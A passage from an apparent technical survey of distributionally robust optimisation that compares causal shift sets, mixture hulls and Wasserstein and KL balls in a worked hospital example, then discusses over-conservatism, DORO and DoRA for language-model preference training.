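The second line follows from the first because the risk of $\beta$ under $P$ is the quadratic form of $\Omega_P$ at $(\beta,-1)$. This method reduces to ERM on equally weighted environments at $\gamma=0$, whereas anchor regression and DRIG reduce to ERM at $\gamma=1$.

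The set resembles the early moment-based sets in DRO, except that the bound comes from differences between environments. It includes distributions that no intervention on the system could produce, so the theorem holds without causal assumptions. The theorem does not establish whether a future environment lies in the set.

In the decomposition, the penalty is zero at $\beta=\bar\beta$, so for every $\gamma$ the set $C_\gamma$ contains only distributions on which $\bar\beta$ has at most its average training error. Suppose two training hospitals have the same causal coefficients, but the noise in the length of stay has variance 1 at one and 9 at the other. The errors of $\bar\beta$ are then 1 and 9, which average to 5, so the noisier hospital lies outside $C_\gamma$ however large $\gamma$ is.

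Berarducci and colleagues tested the method on the same single-cell data as Shen and colleagues, but without selecting difficult cases. They trained on the 11,485 cells without an intervention and on 1,120 cells with an intervention on one of four input genes. They chose $\gamma=1.93$ by cross-validation on these two environments. ERM had lower error than causal regularisation in about 75% of 417 new environments. Most of the differences were small, but causal regularisation did much better in a minority of environments.

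An approximate classification placed 121 of the new environments in the set for $\gamma=0$ and another 77 in the set for $\gamma=1.93$. The guarantee doesn't apply to the other 219, which are more than half of the total. Accuracy losses were frequent but small in this experiment, which is more representative of the usual loss than the one on the 50 hardest environments.

With only 100 training cells from each environment, the result reversed, and ERM had the lower error in 22.8% of the new environments. Berarducci and colleagues attribute this to sampling error, which affects ERM more when data are scarce. Part of the benefit in small samples may therefore come from ordinary regularisation rather than protection against a change in distribution.

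### Conditions on the shift and the data

The linear guarantees for causal sets require that the mechanisms stay the same. In the hospital example, each test must keep adding one day to the stay. If a faster laboratory cuts this to half a day, the coefficient changes, and the new distribution is outside the set however loose the bound on the testing policy is. Causal regularisation replaces this requirement with a bound on second moments, which the new distribution may or may not satisfy.

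The training environments also have to differ, since anchor regression and DRIG, like group DRO, return the ERM solution when the environments are identical. If they differ only a little, the estimated differences are mostly noise, which a large $\gamma$ magnifies. Some methods can also use only certain types of difference. In the first example, the two training hospitals have policies of $+1$ and $-1$ relative to the average. Anchor regression can use this difference, but because the two values have the same square, causal regularisation cannot unless the modeller measures the variables from a different zero point.

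DRIG's main theorem assumes a reference environment, but real data may not contain one, as with the intensive-care patients. Shen and colleagues proved the same guarantee under a weaker condition and checked how often that condition holds. They generated 10,000 random sets of three environments without a reference environment. In each set, two environments had weak interventions and one had strong interventions. The weaker condition held in 3,480 of the sets.

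As with REx, a higher strength extends protection only in directions in which the training environments already differ.

The modeller still has to choose the strength. Shen and colleagues recommend relying on knowledge of the field when there are no data from the test environment. Inputs from that environment can help even before outcomes are known. For example, a new hospital can count the tests its doctors order before it knows how long the patients will stay. Kostin and colleagues note that such data give a bound $M$ directly.

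Shen and colleagues also have two versions of DRIG that use test data to set the strength. One chooses $\gamma$ and the environment weights, and the other adjusts the strength separately in each direction. On pooled data from the 50 difficult single-cell environments, both had lower errors than the methods that used only training data, even with fairly few labelled test cells. The second, more flexible version also did better than a regression fitted only to the labelled test cells, though the gap shrank as the number of those cells grew.

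## One prediction problem worked under each robustness set

A single prediction problem shows how much the choice of set matters. The example below is invented, and its figures are original calculations rather than results from a paper. As in the earlier hospital example, $X$ is the number of tests that doctors order for a patient and $Y$ is the length of stay in days. Both are deviations from the first hospital's averages:

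$$X=a+\eta,\qquad Y=X+\xi.$$

Each hospital orders $a$ extra tests for every patient, and each test adds a day to the stay. The noise terms are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.5. The covariance is positive because severely ill patients have more tests and also stay longer for other reasons. The training hospitals have $a=0$ and $a=1$, and the target hospital has $a=2$.

The model predicts $bX$, with no intercept. Its error is $(1-b)(a+\eta)+\xi$, so its risk is

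$$R_a(b)=(1-b)^2(1+a^2)+(1-b)+1.$$

Each row of the table gives the slope that minimises the worst-case risk over one robustness set. The two balls are centred on the first hospital and are just large enough to include the target.

| Robustness set | Slope $b$ | Risk at $a=0$ | Risk at $a=2$ | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital only (ERM) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Mixture hull of both training hospitals | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 0.88 |
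| Causal shift set, $a^2\le4$ | 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Causal shift set, any $a$ (causal coefficient) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kullback-Leibler ball, radius 2.67 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 6.35 |
| Wasserstein ball, radius 2.83 | 0.299 | 2.19 | 4.16 | 19.65 |

For any slope other than 1, the risk rises with $a^2$, and at a slope of 1 it is the same for every $a$, so no distribution in the mixture hull has a higher risk than the second hospital. Group DRO minimises $2(1-b)^2+(1-b)+1$, which gives a slope of 1.25. The target lies outside the hull, and the model's risk there exceeds the certificate. That risk is still well below ERM's, because the training hospitals differ from each other in the same way that the target differs from them.

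If the testing policy stays at $a=0$, every slope other than 1.5 gives less accurate predictions. Compared with ERM, the error is higher by 0.06 for the mixture hull, 0.16 for the limited causal set, 0.25 for the causal coefficient and 1.44 for the Wasserstein ball.

### Several methods that give a slope of 1.1

With the bound $a^2\le4$, the worst-case risk over the causal shift set is $5(1-b)^2+(1-b)+1$. It is smallest at $b=1.1$, and no other slope has a lower risk at the target. The general formula of Kostin and colleagues gives the same slope, $1+0.5/(4+1)=1.1$.

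To calculate this slope, the modeller has to know that each test adds one day. The first hospital's data alone don't determine this, because they would look the same if each test added 1.5 days and the two noise terms were uncorrelated, with a variance of 0.75 for $\xi$. Adding the second hospital's data determines the effect if it is the same at both hospitals. From the first hospital to the second, the average of $X^2$ rises from 1 to 2 and the average of $XY$ from 1.5 to 2.5, so the causal coefficient is $(2.5-1.5)/(2-1)=1$.

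MM-REx and DRIG arrive at the same slope by extrapolating the training risks. With two environments and a minimum weight of −3, the objective in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* puts weight 4 on the higher risk and −3 on the lower:

$$4R_1(b)-3R_0(b)=5(1-b)^2+(1-b)+1.$$

DRIG with $\gamma=8$ and equal weights minimises $R_0+8\cdot\tfrac12(R_1-R_0)$, which is the same expression. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG and anchor regression coincide when environments differ only by additive shifts in their averages and one environment is unshifted, so anchor regression with $\gamma=8$ and $a$ as the anchor also minimises this expression.

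All these methods need a number that the training data do not supply. A minimum weight of −3, a $\gamma$ of 8 and a bound of 4 on $a^2$ all correspond to the same assumption, that the target's policy may differ from the first hospital's by up to twice as much as the second hospital's does. A modeller who believed this would get 1.1 with any of the three methods.

The extrapolated distribution that MM-REx uses differs from the target's. It is four times the second hospital's density minus three times the first's, which is negative for every value of $X$ below about 0.21. The average of $X$ is 4 under these weights and 2 at the target. The two risks agree because the mean squared error of a linear model without an intercept depends only on the averages of $X^2$, $XY$ and $Y^2$, and the weights reproduce the target's values for all three.

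### The Wasserstein ball

Tests and stays both average two units higher at the target than at the first hospital. The spread around the averages is the same, so the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the averages, $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\approx2.83$. Kuhn and colleagues present a formula for the distance between normal distributions, which gives the same value.

Moving a patient by $(\Delta X,\Delta Y)$ changes the prediction error by $\Delta Y-b\,\Delta X$, which is at most $\sqrt{1+b^2}$ times the distance moved. The worst-case risk over a ball of radius $r$ is therefore

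$$\Big(\sqrt{R_0(b)}+r\sqrt{1+b^2}\Big)^2.$$

The same factor appears in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026), in an upper bound that also covers nonlinear models. For a straight line the bound is exact, because the adversary can move every patient in the most damaging direction. At $r=2.83$ the certificate is smallest at a slope of about 0.299, where it equals $(1.48+2.95)^2\approx19.65$.

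The slope falls this far because the ball includes shifts that have little in common with a change in testing policy. With a slope of 1, the real shift leaves every prediction error unchanged, because it adds two tests and two days in hospital for everyone. But the ball also contains a hospital at the same distance where patients have two more tests and go home two days earlier, which changes each error by four days. A model can limit its losses from such shifts only by relying less on the number of tests.

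The worst distribution for the chosen slope doesn't change the average number of tests. For each day by which a patient's stay exceeds the prediction, the adversary adds another 1.83 days to the stay and removes 0.55 tests. It makes the opposite changes for patients whose stays are shorter than predicted. The root-mean-square error grows from 1.48 to 4.43 days.

The Wasserstein model, with a slope of 1.1, does well by its own criterion. Its worst-case risk over the same ball is 26.6, compared with 35.6 for ERM. But its accuracy at the target is the worst in the table, and its certificate there is almost five times its actual risk.

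The worst-case squared error over an order-one Wasserstein ball is infinite, so such a ball would be useless here. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, exclude every order below two for this reason. In their version, the adversary moves only the inputs. For this problem, the best slope is then zero at any radius above about 0.87, and the model predicts the first hospital's average stay for every patient. Its certificate is 3, but its risk at the target is 7. No ball of this kind contains the target at any radius, because stays are longer at the target and the adversary can't change them.

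### The Kullback-Leibler ball

A Kullback-Leibler (KL) ball of any radius returns ERM here. At the first hospital, the error of the model with slope $b$ is normal with variance $R_0(b)$. An adversary who reweights patients raises the mean squared error most efficiently by widening this distribution, which multiplies the variance by some factor $\kappa$. The divergence this uses up is

$$\tfrac12(\kappa-1-\log\kappa),$$

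which does not depend on $b$. With a given radius, the adversary can therefore multiply every model's risk by the same $\kappa$, and the slope with the lowest ordinary risk also has the lowest worst-case risk.

Levy and Nikoukhah (2010), in *Robust State Space Filtering under Incremental Model Perturbations*, state a more general theorem. When the centre of the ball is normal, ordinary least squares has the lowest worst-case squared error of all predictors, including nonlinear ones. Fauß, Dytso and Poor (2020), in *MMSE Bounds Under Kullback–Leibler Divergence Constraints on the Joint Input-Output Distribution*, prove the same result and give an explicit formula for $\kappa$.

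The target's divergence from the first hospital is $8/3\approx2.67$. At that radius $\kappa$ is about 8.47, so the certificate is $8.47\times0.75\approx6.35$. The certificate is valid, since ERM's risk at the target is 1.75, but the robust training did not change the model.

This certificate is much lower than the Wasserstein one, partly because the KL divergence depends on how tests and stays vary together. A shift that adds two tests and removes two days has a divergence of 18.7, seven times that of the real shift, because patients with many tests and short stays are rare at the first hospital. The KL ball therefore excludes this shift, although its Wasserstein distance is the same as that of the real shift.

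### A ball that works without containing the target

A much smaller Wasserstein ball gives a far better model. At a radius of about 0.57, the best slope is 1.1, the same as for the causal shift set, and the risk at the target is 0.95. The target is five times this radius away, so the ball's certificate of 3.23 does not cover it.

Any radius between zero and about 1.18 gives a lower risk at the target than ERM, because ERM's slope is 1.5, the best slope at the target is 1.1, and a ball shrinks the slope towards zero. Beyond 1.18 the model does worse than ERM, and the guarantee doesn't apply until the radius reaches 2.83. A modeller who tuned the radius on data like the target's would pick one near 0.57 and could wrongly conclude from the lower risk that the ball describes the shift well.

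Changing the covariance from 0.5 to −0.5 reverses the direction. This could happen if some patients asked for more tests but were healthier than average. ERM's slope is then 0.5 and the causal shift set's is 0.9, and their risks at the target are still 1.75 and 0.95. The Wasserstein ball still shrinks the slope towards zero, away from both 0.9 and the causal value of 1, so no positive radius improves on ERM at this target. At a radius of 0.57, the slope is about 0.34 and the risk at the target is 2.52. At a radius of 2.83, the risk is about 3.9.

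### When the effect of a test changes

The causal shift set has an advantage in all these comparisons because the target follows the equations that define the set. Suppose the target hospital also has a faster laboratory, so each test adds half a day instead of a full day. The coefficient on $X$ falls from 1 to 0.5, and the risk at the target becomes $5(0.5-b)^2+(0.5-b)+1$.

| Robustness set | Slope $b$ | Risk at the changed target | Certificate |
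|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture hull | 1.25 | 3.06 | 0.88 |
| Causal shift set, $a^2\le4$ | 1.1 | 2.20 | 0.95 |
| Causal coefficient | 1 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Kullback-Leibler ball (same model as ERM) | 1.5 | 5.00 | 6.35 |
| Wasserstein ball, radius 2.83 | 0.299 | 1.40 | 19.65 |

The model from the limited causal set now has more than twice the risk that its certificate allows. At $a=2$ the risk already equalled the certified limit of 0.95, so any change in the coefficient, in either direction, would have pushed it above that limit. The modeller could not have learned from the training data that the coefficient might change, because it is 1 at both training hospitals.

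The Wasserstein model has the lowest risk in the table, and its certificate holds because the changed target is inside the ball. The target's distance from the first hospital is about 2.28, less than the original target's 2.83, because stays rise by only one day on average. In KL divergence, the changed target is further away than the original, at 4.83 rather than 2.67. It lies outside the KL ball, so the certificate of 6.35 does not cover it, even though the risk of 5 is below that value.

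The Wasserstein model's lower risk depends on the size and direction of the change. Its slope predicts better than a slope of 1.1 only if the coefficient at the target falls below about 0.6. If each test added 1.5 days instead, the causal set's model would again have a risk of 2.2, while the Wasserstein model's would be 9.4. That target is also too far away to be in the ball. The ball offers some protection against a failure that the causal set assumes cannot happen, but in this example that protection adds 3.2 to the risk when the assumption is correct.

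### The role of normal noise and a linear model

Most of these figures don't depend on the noise being normal. The slopes for ERM, the mixture hull, the causal sets, REx and DRIG would be the same for any noise with the same variances and covariance.

The Wasserstein figures are equally general. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, give conditions for the worst case to take this penalised form that do not include normality. The distance to the original target is the length of the move, whatever the noise distribution. For the changed target, keeping each patient's noise terms fixed while changing the policy and the coefficient gives a mean squared move of 5.25, so the distance is at most 2.29 and the ball contains this target too.

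The KL result depends on the shape of the noise. The argument requires that changing the slope only stretch or shrink the distribution of errors. If it also changes the distribution's shape, $\kappa$ differs between slopes and the robust model may no longer be ERM. Levy and Nikoukhah note that the solution is difficult to characterise when the centre is not normal. With tails like a Laplace distribution's, which are heavier than normal, the worst-case squared error is infinite for every slope at any positive radius, so the KL ball cannot rank the models.

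Fauß and colleagues call their result surprising because linear predictors are well known to be sensitive to outliers. They explain that a KL ball around a normal distribution limits how probable extreme outliers can be. So ERM's optimality over the ball is not evidence that it would withstand a few badly corrupted records.

The group DRO and MM-REx results depend on the model having no intercept. At a hospital with policy $a$, the average stay of patients with $X=x$ is $1.5x-0.5a$, so the shift in policy lowers the best line by a day at the target without changing its slope. Adding an intercept doesn't change the solutions for ERM at the first hospital, both balls and both causal sets, provided the causal set allows shifts in either direction. But group DRO now gives a slope of 1.4 and an intercept of −0.2, with a risk of 0.80 at both training hospitals and 1.12 at the target. Because the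 training risks are equal, as in Arjovsky's example, MM-REx gives the same line for any negative minimum weight and no longer extrapolates to the target.

The linearity assumption matters most at the target hospital, where half of the patients have $X$ above 2, compared with 2% at the first training hospital and 16% at the second. If the effect of a test levelled off at high values of $X$, the training data would contain little evidence of it, and the causal set's certificate could fail even though the mechanism was the same at all three hospitals.

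## The argument that neighbourhood sets are over-conservative

In the worked example, a Wasserstein ball wide enough to include the target hospital gave worse predictions there than any other set. Critics of neighbourhood sets expect this to happen often. Shen and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a training distribution and three possible test distributions, all displaced from it in the same direction. A ball that includes the most distant of the three needs a large radius, and it then "protects against many more distributions than necessary". The argument has four premises:

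1. Real shifts are large, but they run in few directions.
2. A ball that reaches such a shift must be large in every direction.
3. A ball of that size contains implausible distributions.
4. Guarding against implausible distributions makes a model less accurate on plausible ones.

### Sparse and dense shifts

A change in testing policy moves a hospital's data in one direction. In *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024) call such shifts sparse because they affect only part of the system that generates the data. They argue that many real shifts are instead dense, arising from many small random changes that affect every part of the distribution. For example, when several teams repeat an experiment under one protocol, nobody changes a mechanism on purpose, but small unintended differences add up.

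Jeong and Rothenhäusler's evidence comes from gene activity in 44 human tissues from 450 donors. They drew 1,000 random pairs of genes, measured how strongly each pair varies together in each tissue, and compared the tissues. A straight line explained 71% of the variation for one pair of tissues and 2% for another. A model in which each tissue's distribution is a random reweighting of a common one implies straight lines like the first, and they know of no earlier model of shift that does. The data show that dense shifts exist, but not how common they are among the shifts that occur in deployment, which are seldom changes of tissue.

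A ball can still be too cautious when shifts are dense, even though the premise about few directions is then false. Suppose a shift multiplies the probability of each of 100 equally large groups of patients by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance 0.25. The chi-squared divergence between the old and new populations is then about 0.25. Jeong and Rothenhäusler's main theorem implies that such a shift typically changes a model's average loss by $\sqrt{0.25/100}=0.05$ standard deviations of the loss, and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. The worst distribution in a chi-squared ball of radius 0.25 raises the average loss by $\sqrt{0.25}=0.5$ standard deviations, ten times as much, because it moves probability towards patients for whom the model's loss is high, whereas random changes mostly cancel out.

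Dense shifts are also a problem for causal shift sets. Jeong and Rothenhäusler point out that such shifts may leave no invariant relationship for a method to find.

### What a large ball contains

A transport-distance ball that includes a shift of two units in one direction includes shifts of the same size in every direction, unless the modeller builds knowledge of the likely direction into the distance. The share of irrelevant directions rises quickly as inputs are added. If the inputs are on a common scale, the share of directions within 30 degrees of the true one falls from a sixth with two inputs to about one in 3,500 with ten.

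Divergence balls are less even. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) ball in the worked example excluded a shift that the Wasserstein ball allowed, because patients with many tests and short stays were rare in training. But a divergence ball lets the adversary choose the weight of every case separately, which is a great deal of freedom of another kind. The adversary can raise the probability of exactly those patients whom a model misclassifies. If a second model makes its mistakes on other patients, the same ball contains a population full of those. Few real changes select cases by a model's mistakes. (Spam is an exception, since senders look for messages that get past the filter.)

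Large balls contain implausible distributions, but this does no harm by itself, because minimax training depends only on the worst distribution for each model. Implausible distributions can reduce accuracy only if they are the worst ones and also change which model is chosen. In classification, they can be the worst ones without changing the choice.

### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

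Hu and colleagues prove three theorems about f-divergence balls and classification. Let $R(\theta)$ be a classifier's ordinary error rate and $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ its worst-case error rate over the ball. Theorem 1 states that if $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)<1$, then

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)<R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)\iff R(\theta_1)<R(\theta_2).$$

The proof needs only two weights. Suppose an adversary has found the most damaging weights for a classifier with error rate $e$. Replace the weights of all misclassified cases with their average, and do the same for the correctly classified cases. The weighted error rate stays the same, and because $f$ is convex, the divergence cannot rise. The adversary therefore loses nothing by using one weight for mistakes and one for correct answers. To raise the error rate from $e$ to $q$, these weights must be $q/e$ and $(1-q)/(1-e)$, and the divergence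 they use up is

$$d(q,e)=e\,f\!\left(\frac qe\right)+(1-e)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-e}\right).$$

The worst-case error rate is the largest $q$ that keeps $d(q,e)$ within the radius, so it depends on the classifier only through the ordinary error rate $e$. If $e$ is higher, both ratios are closer to 1 and the same $q$ uses less divergence, so the adversary can reach a higher $q$. The worst-case error rate therefore always rises with $e$ until the worst case reaches 100%.

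For conditional value at risk (CVaR), Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in one line, in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, that the worst-case error rate is $\min\{1,e/\alpha\}$, where $e$ is the average error rate and $\alpha$ is the fraction of cases counted as the worst. This never falls as $e$ rises. The proof requires each case to have a loss of 0 or 1, so they propose a classifier that picks one of several models at random, whose expected loss can be in between. Suppose five models each have 90% accuracy and no two of them make a mistake on the same case. A random choice among them still has 90% accuracy, but its expected loss on the worst tenth of cases is 0.2, compared with 1 for any single model.

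The example makes randomisation look better than it is, since a majority vote of the same five models would be right every time. Zhai and colleagues do prove in general that a randomised classifier's CVaR is never higher than that of a deterministic one with the same average accuracy. But this protection is an average over random draws, and each patient still receives one prediction, which may be wrong.

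In Theorem 2, Hu and colleagues consider training with a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss, when the class of models is unrestricted and the training distribution is known exactly. They show that any robust solution agrees with the best ordinary classifier wherever the worst-case distribution puts probability, and that at least one robust solution agrees with it wherever the training distribution puts probability.

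The proof is by contradiction. Suppose 70% of patients with certain records have long stays, but the robust model predicts a short stay for them. This prediction could be optimal only if the adversary gave the short-stay patients in this group much more weight than the long-stay ones. But the model does well on the short-stay patients, so the adversary could raise the loss by moving some weight to the long-stay ones. This would also make the weights more equal, which lowers the divergence. The original weights were therefore not the worst possible.

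Theorem 3 covers limited data and a limited class of models. It shows that any stationary point of the robust objective is also a stationary point of ERM with some steeper loss, because the adversary sets each example's weight by that example's loss alone. With a KL ball's exponential weights, the logistic loss at $\lambda=1$ becomes the exponential loss, another standard classification loss. Under the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the score is about twice as large for a badly misclassified example with a score of −5 as for a borderline example with a score of 0. Under the exponential loss, it is 148 times as large.

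These theorems show a robust objective that returns, or targets, the classifier that is best for the training distribution. None of them establishes an accuracy cost, and they count against the idea that every large ball makes a model over-conservative.

### Grouped weights and what they cost

All three proofs depend on weights that vary freely from case to case. Hu and colleagues therefore require cases in the same category to share a weight. The modeller sorts the training data into categories, such as class labels, and the adversary may change only how common each category is. The new set contains the mixtures of these categories within a chosen divergence of the training mix, so it is a bounded version of the mixture hull.

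A small example shows why this breaks the equivalence. Suppose 80% of patients are under 65. Classifier A misclassifies 2% of the younger patients and 42% of the older ones, so its overall error is 10%. Classifier B misclassifies 12% of each group. If the adversary can double the weight of any case, A's worst-case error is 20% and B's is 24%, so A is still better, as Theorem 1 implies. If the adversary can only double the share of older patients, A's worst-case error is 18% and B's is still 12%.

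For the chi-squared divergence and a small radius $\delta$, Hu and colleagues write the grouped worst case as

$$R(\theta)+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\big(R_z(\theta)-R(\theta)\big)^2},$$

where $p(z)$ is the share of category $z$ and $R_z$ its error rate. The second term penalises unequal error rates across categories, which ordinary error ignores.

Their experiments used linear classifiers, a KL radius of 0.5 and 50 random splits of each dataset. They compared ERM, the unrestricted ball and the grouped set, first with the classes as categories and then with subcategories within the classes. The table gives selected error rates in per cent. "Worst" is the highest error over changes in the category mix within the same radius.

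| Data | Categories | ERM: ordinary, worst | Ball: ordinary, worst | Grouped set: ordinary, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Classes | 15.3, 30.4 | 15.4, 30.4 | 18.7, 19.1 |
| Blood | Classes | 22.4, 62.3 | 26.7, 53.5 | 33.4, 36.7 |
| Phishing | Classes | 6.1, 7.6 | 6.4, 8.2 | 6.0, 6.5 |
| Satimage | Classes | 25.2, 39.5 | 30.8, 47.9 | 32.2, 39.6 |
| Letter | Subcategories | 17.5, 52.1 | 28.0, 60.1 | 34.2, 43.0 |

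The ball had a higher ordinary error (error on data without a shift) than ERM in all 12 comparisons, though the difference on Adult was only 0.1 points. Its worst error was also higher than ERM's in nine. The grouped set had a lower worst error than ERM in 11 of the 12, but its ordinary error was higher than ERM's in 11 and higher than the ball's in ten.

Whether the grouped set is worth using depends on how far the class mix shifts. Adult has two classes, so each model's error changes linearly with their shares. The grouped model is 3.4 points less accurate than ERM at the starting mix and at least 11.3 points more accurate at ERM's worst mix, so it overtakes ERM less than a quarter of the way between the two.

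The test favours the grouped set because the grouped model is trained on the quantity that "worst" measures. ERM does better on Adult when we instead measure worst-case error over the unrestricted ball of the same radius, which the formula for $d(q,e)$ puts at about 59% for ERM and 64% for the grouped model.

### Outliers

On Satimage, the ball's ordinary error was 5.6 points higher than ERM's, although the theorems might suggest that the two would match in these experiments. Hu and colleagues suspect the cause is outliers, such as mislabelled records, which gain influence under a steeper loss.

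*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021), from the same group as *Boosted CVaR Classification*, tested this explanation by training small neural networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. CVaR and chi-squared balls both gave lower accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then fitted an ERM model, removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining data, both robust methods were stable and performed well. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM got slightly worse and the robust methods got much worse.

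The flipped labels are stronger evidence than the result from removing the hardest fifth of the data. That fifth also includes genuine but difficult cases, which robust training is meant to handle, so the result doesn't prove that the removed examples were errors.

In each batch of training examples, their remedy, DORO, drops the small fraction $\epsilon$ with the highest losses, calculates the usual worst-case objective on the rest and updates the model. The table shows results for the chi-squared ball on three datasets, with accuracies in per cent. CelebA is the set of celebrity photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used, and CivilComments contains online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not.

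| Data | ERM: average, worst group | Ball: average, worst group | Ball with DORO: average, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3, 68.8 | 67.9, 67.3 | 69.6, 69.2 |
| CelebA | 95.0, 53.9 | 83.9, 67.8 | 82.2, 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 92.0, 64.6 | 90.1, 65.6 | 90.1, 67.2 |

With CVaR, DORO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% on CelebA and from 63.9% to 68.0% on CivilComments. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points, compared with 0.7 for ERM.

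Removing outliers did not fully prevent the loss of average accuracy. On CelebA, the chi-squared ball lowered average accuracy by 11 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 14, and DORO left the average slightly lower still. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on the same photographs, group DRO lowered average accuracy by only about 2 points and raised worst-group accuracy by more than 40. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different networks and Zhai and colleagues checked 16 overlapping groups instead of 4. But we would expect it from the argument, since knowing which groups matter should reduce the average accuracy lost by protecting them.

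DORO has a difficulty of its own, because high loss is a sign both of an error in the data and of membership in a neglected group. The smallest group in CelebA is about 0.8% of the data. In several of the CelebA experiments $\epsilon$ was 1%, which is enough to drop that group entirely. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's risk is at most the larger of three times the DORO objective and

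$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share and $\sigma$ bounds the root mean square of the loss. With $\alpha=0.008$ and $\epsilon=0.005$, this is about 27 times $\sigma$, which guarantees almost nothing.

### Preference training for language models

Researchers have made the same complaint about DRO in language model training. In preference training, developers train a model to favour whichever of several responses to a prompt people prefer. To save money, they often have other language models write some of the responses, and these may differ from what people want. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, treat the training data as a mixture of a target distribution of human-preferred responses and other distributions. They report that ordinary DRO tends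 to be over-pessimistic here, because a few noisy or mislabelled examples with very large losses can dominate the worst case in a KL ball.

Their method, DoRA, first trains classifiers to estimate how likely each response is to come from the target distribution. It combines the estimates for each training example $z$ into a factor $\tilde h(z)$, which is larger for responses that resemble the target, and then minimises

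$$\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\exp\big(\tilde h(z)\,\ell(\theta,z)/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

With $\tilde h=1$ for every example, this is the usual KL objective at a fixed $\lambda$. When $\tilde h$ varies, an example with a high loss and a low $\tilde h$ no longer dominates. The adversary still puts more weight on hard cases, but mostly among responses that resemble the human-preferred ones.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on dialogue and summarisation data. Each prompt had four responses, two of them synthetic. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o preferred the model's response to the dataset's reference response. Listwise DPO, RRHF and LIRE are loss functions for learning from ranked responses.

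| Task and loss | Ordinary training | KL ball | Reweighting by $\tilde h$ only | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, listwise DPO | 75.0 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
| Dialogue, RRHF | 76.5 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 79.8 |
| Dialogue, LIRE | 72.8 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| Summaries, listwise DPO | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 55.3 |
| Summaries, RRHF | 70.0 | 52.8 | 48.3 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, LIRE | 82.5 | 70.0 | 78.3 | 81.0 |

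Compared with ordinary training, the KL ball gained at most one point in three cases and lost between 8 and 17 in the others, which is a large drop in accuracy. But not all of these losses come from the ball. For summaries with RRHF, reweighting without a ball did even worse, and only the two combined beat ordinary training. In dialogue tests, win rates generally fell as Zhu and colleagues made the objective less cautious, and closer to ordinary training, by raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 4.

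DoRA also depends on the assumption that the preferred responses form a single target distribution. This doesn't hold in a third dataset, UltraFeedback, where the preferred responses come from several sources. With that dataset, DoRA slightly lowered listwise DPO's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, from 18.8% to 18.3%, but raised LIRE's from 28.7% to 31.3%.

### The case for caution

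Defenders of neighbourhood sets reply that the caution is intentional. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* cites findings from psychology and neuroscience that many decision-makers have little tolerance for unknown probabilities. A hospital that cannot predict how its patient population will change may reasonably accept a higher average error in exchange for a limit on the worst-case error. Kuhn and colleagues add that ordinary models "over-promise and under-deliver", whereas robust models do the reverse.

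That comparison is between each model's actual error and its own forecast. In the worked example, the forecast for ERM was an error of 0.75, but its actual error was 1.75. The forecast for the Wasserstein model was an error of at most 19.65, and its actual error was 4.16, which is within the limit but more than twice ERM's. A hospital would value this guarantee if it needed a reliable upper limit on error, but not if it wanted good predictions.

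A ball can also match the real shift. In a least-squares experiment in *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), one uncertain quantity ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 in training, and in testing the range is up to eleven times as wide. Every robust method had a significantly lower test loss than ERM, so balls do not always lose accuracy on shifted data. With only one uncertain quantity, there are no irrelevant directions, and the worst cases lie near the ends of the allowed range, where the real shift also adds new data.

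Another reply is that the modeller can tune the radius. Tuning does reduce the loss of test accuracy, but the tuned ball can leave out the group it was meant to protect. For CVaR to cover the smallest group in CelebA, $\alpha$ has to be at most 0.008. With DORO, worst-group accuracy was highest at about 0.25, where the ball is far too small to include that group, so the certificate no longer applies to it. The tuning also used group labels in the validation data. Zhai and colleagues tried to select models without such labels, but none of their strategies was satisfactory. This undermines one of the main attractions of a ball, which is that it doesn't require group labels.

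### Known size and known direction

The most careful defence comes from Li and colleagues, whose bounds from August 2026 compare DRO with robust satisficing. For an acceptable loss $\tau$, robust satisficing looks for the decision with the smallest $k$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\le\tau+k\,d_W(P,\hat P_n)\quad\text{for every distribution }P,$$

where $d_W$ is the order-one Wasserstein distance and $\hat P_n$ is the training sample. Its bound on the excess loss at the target contains $k$ times the size of the shift, plus the extra training loss that $\tau$ allows.

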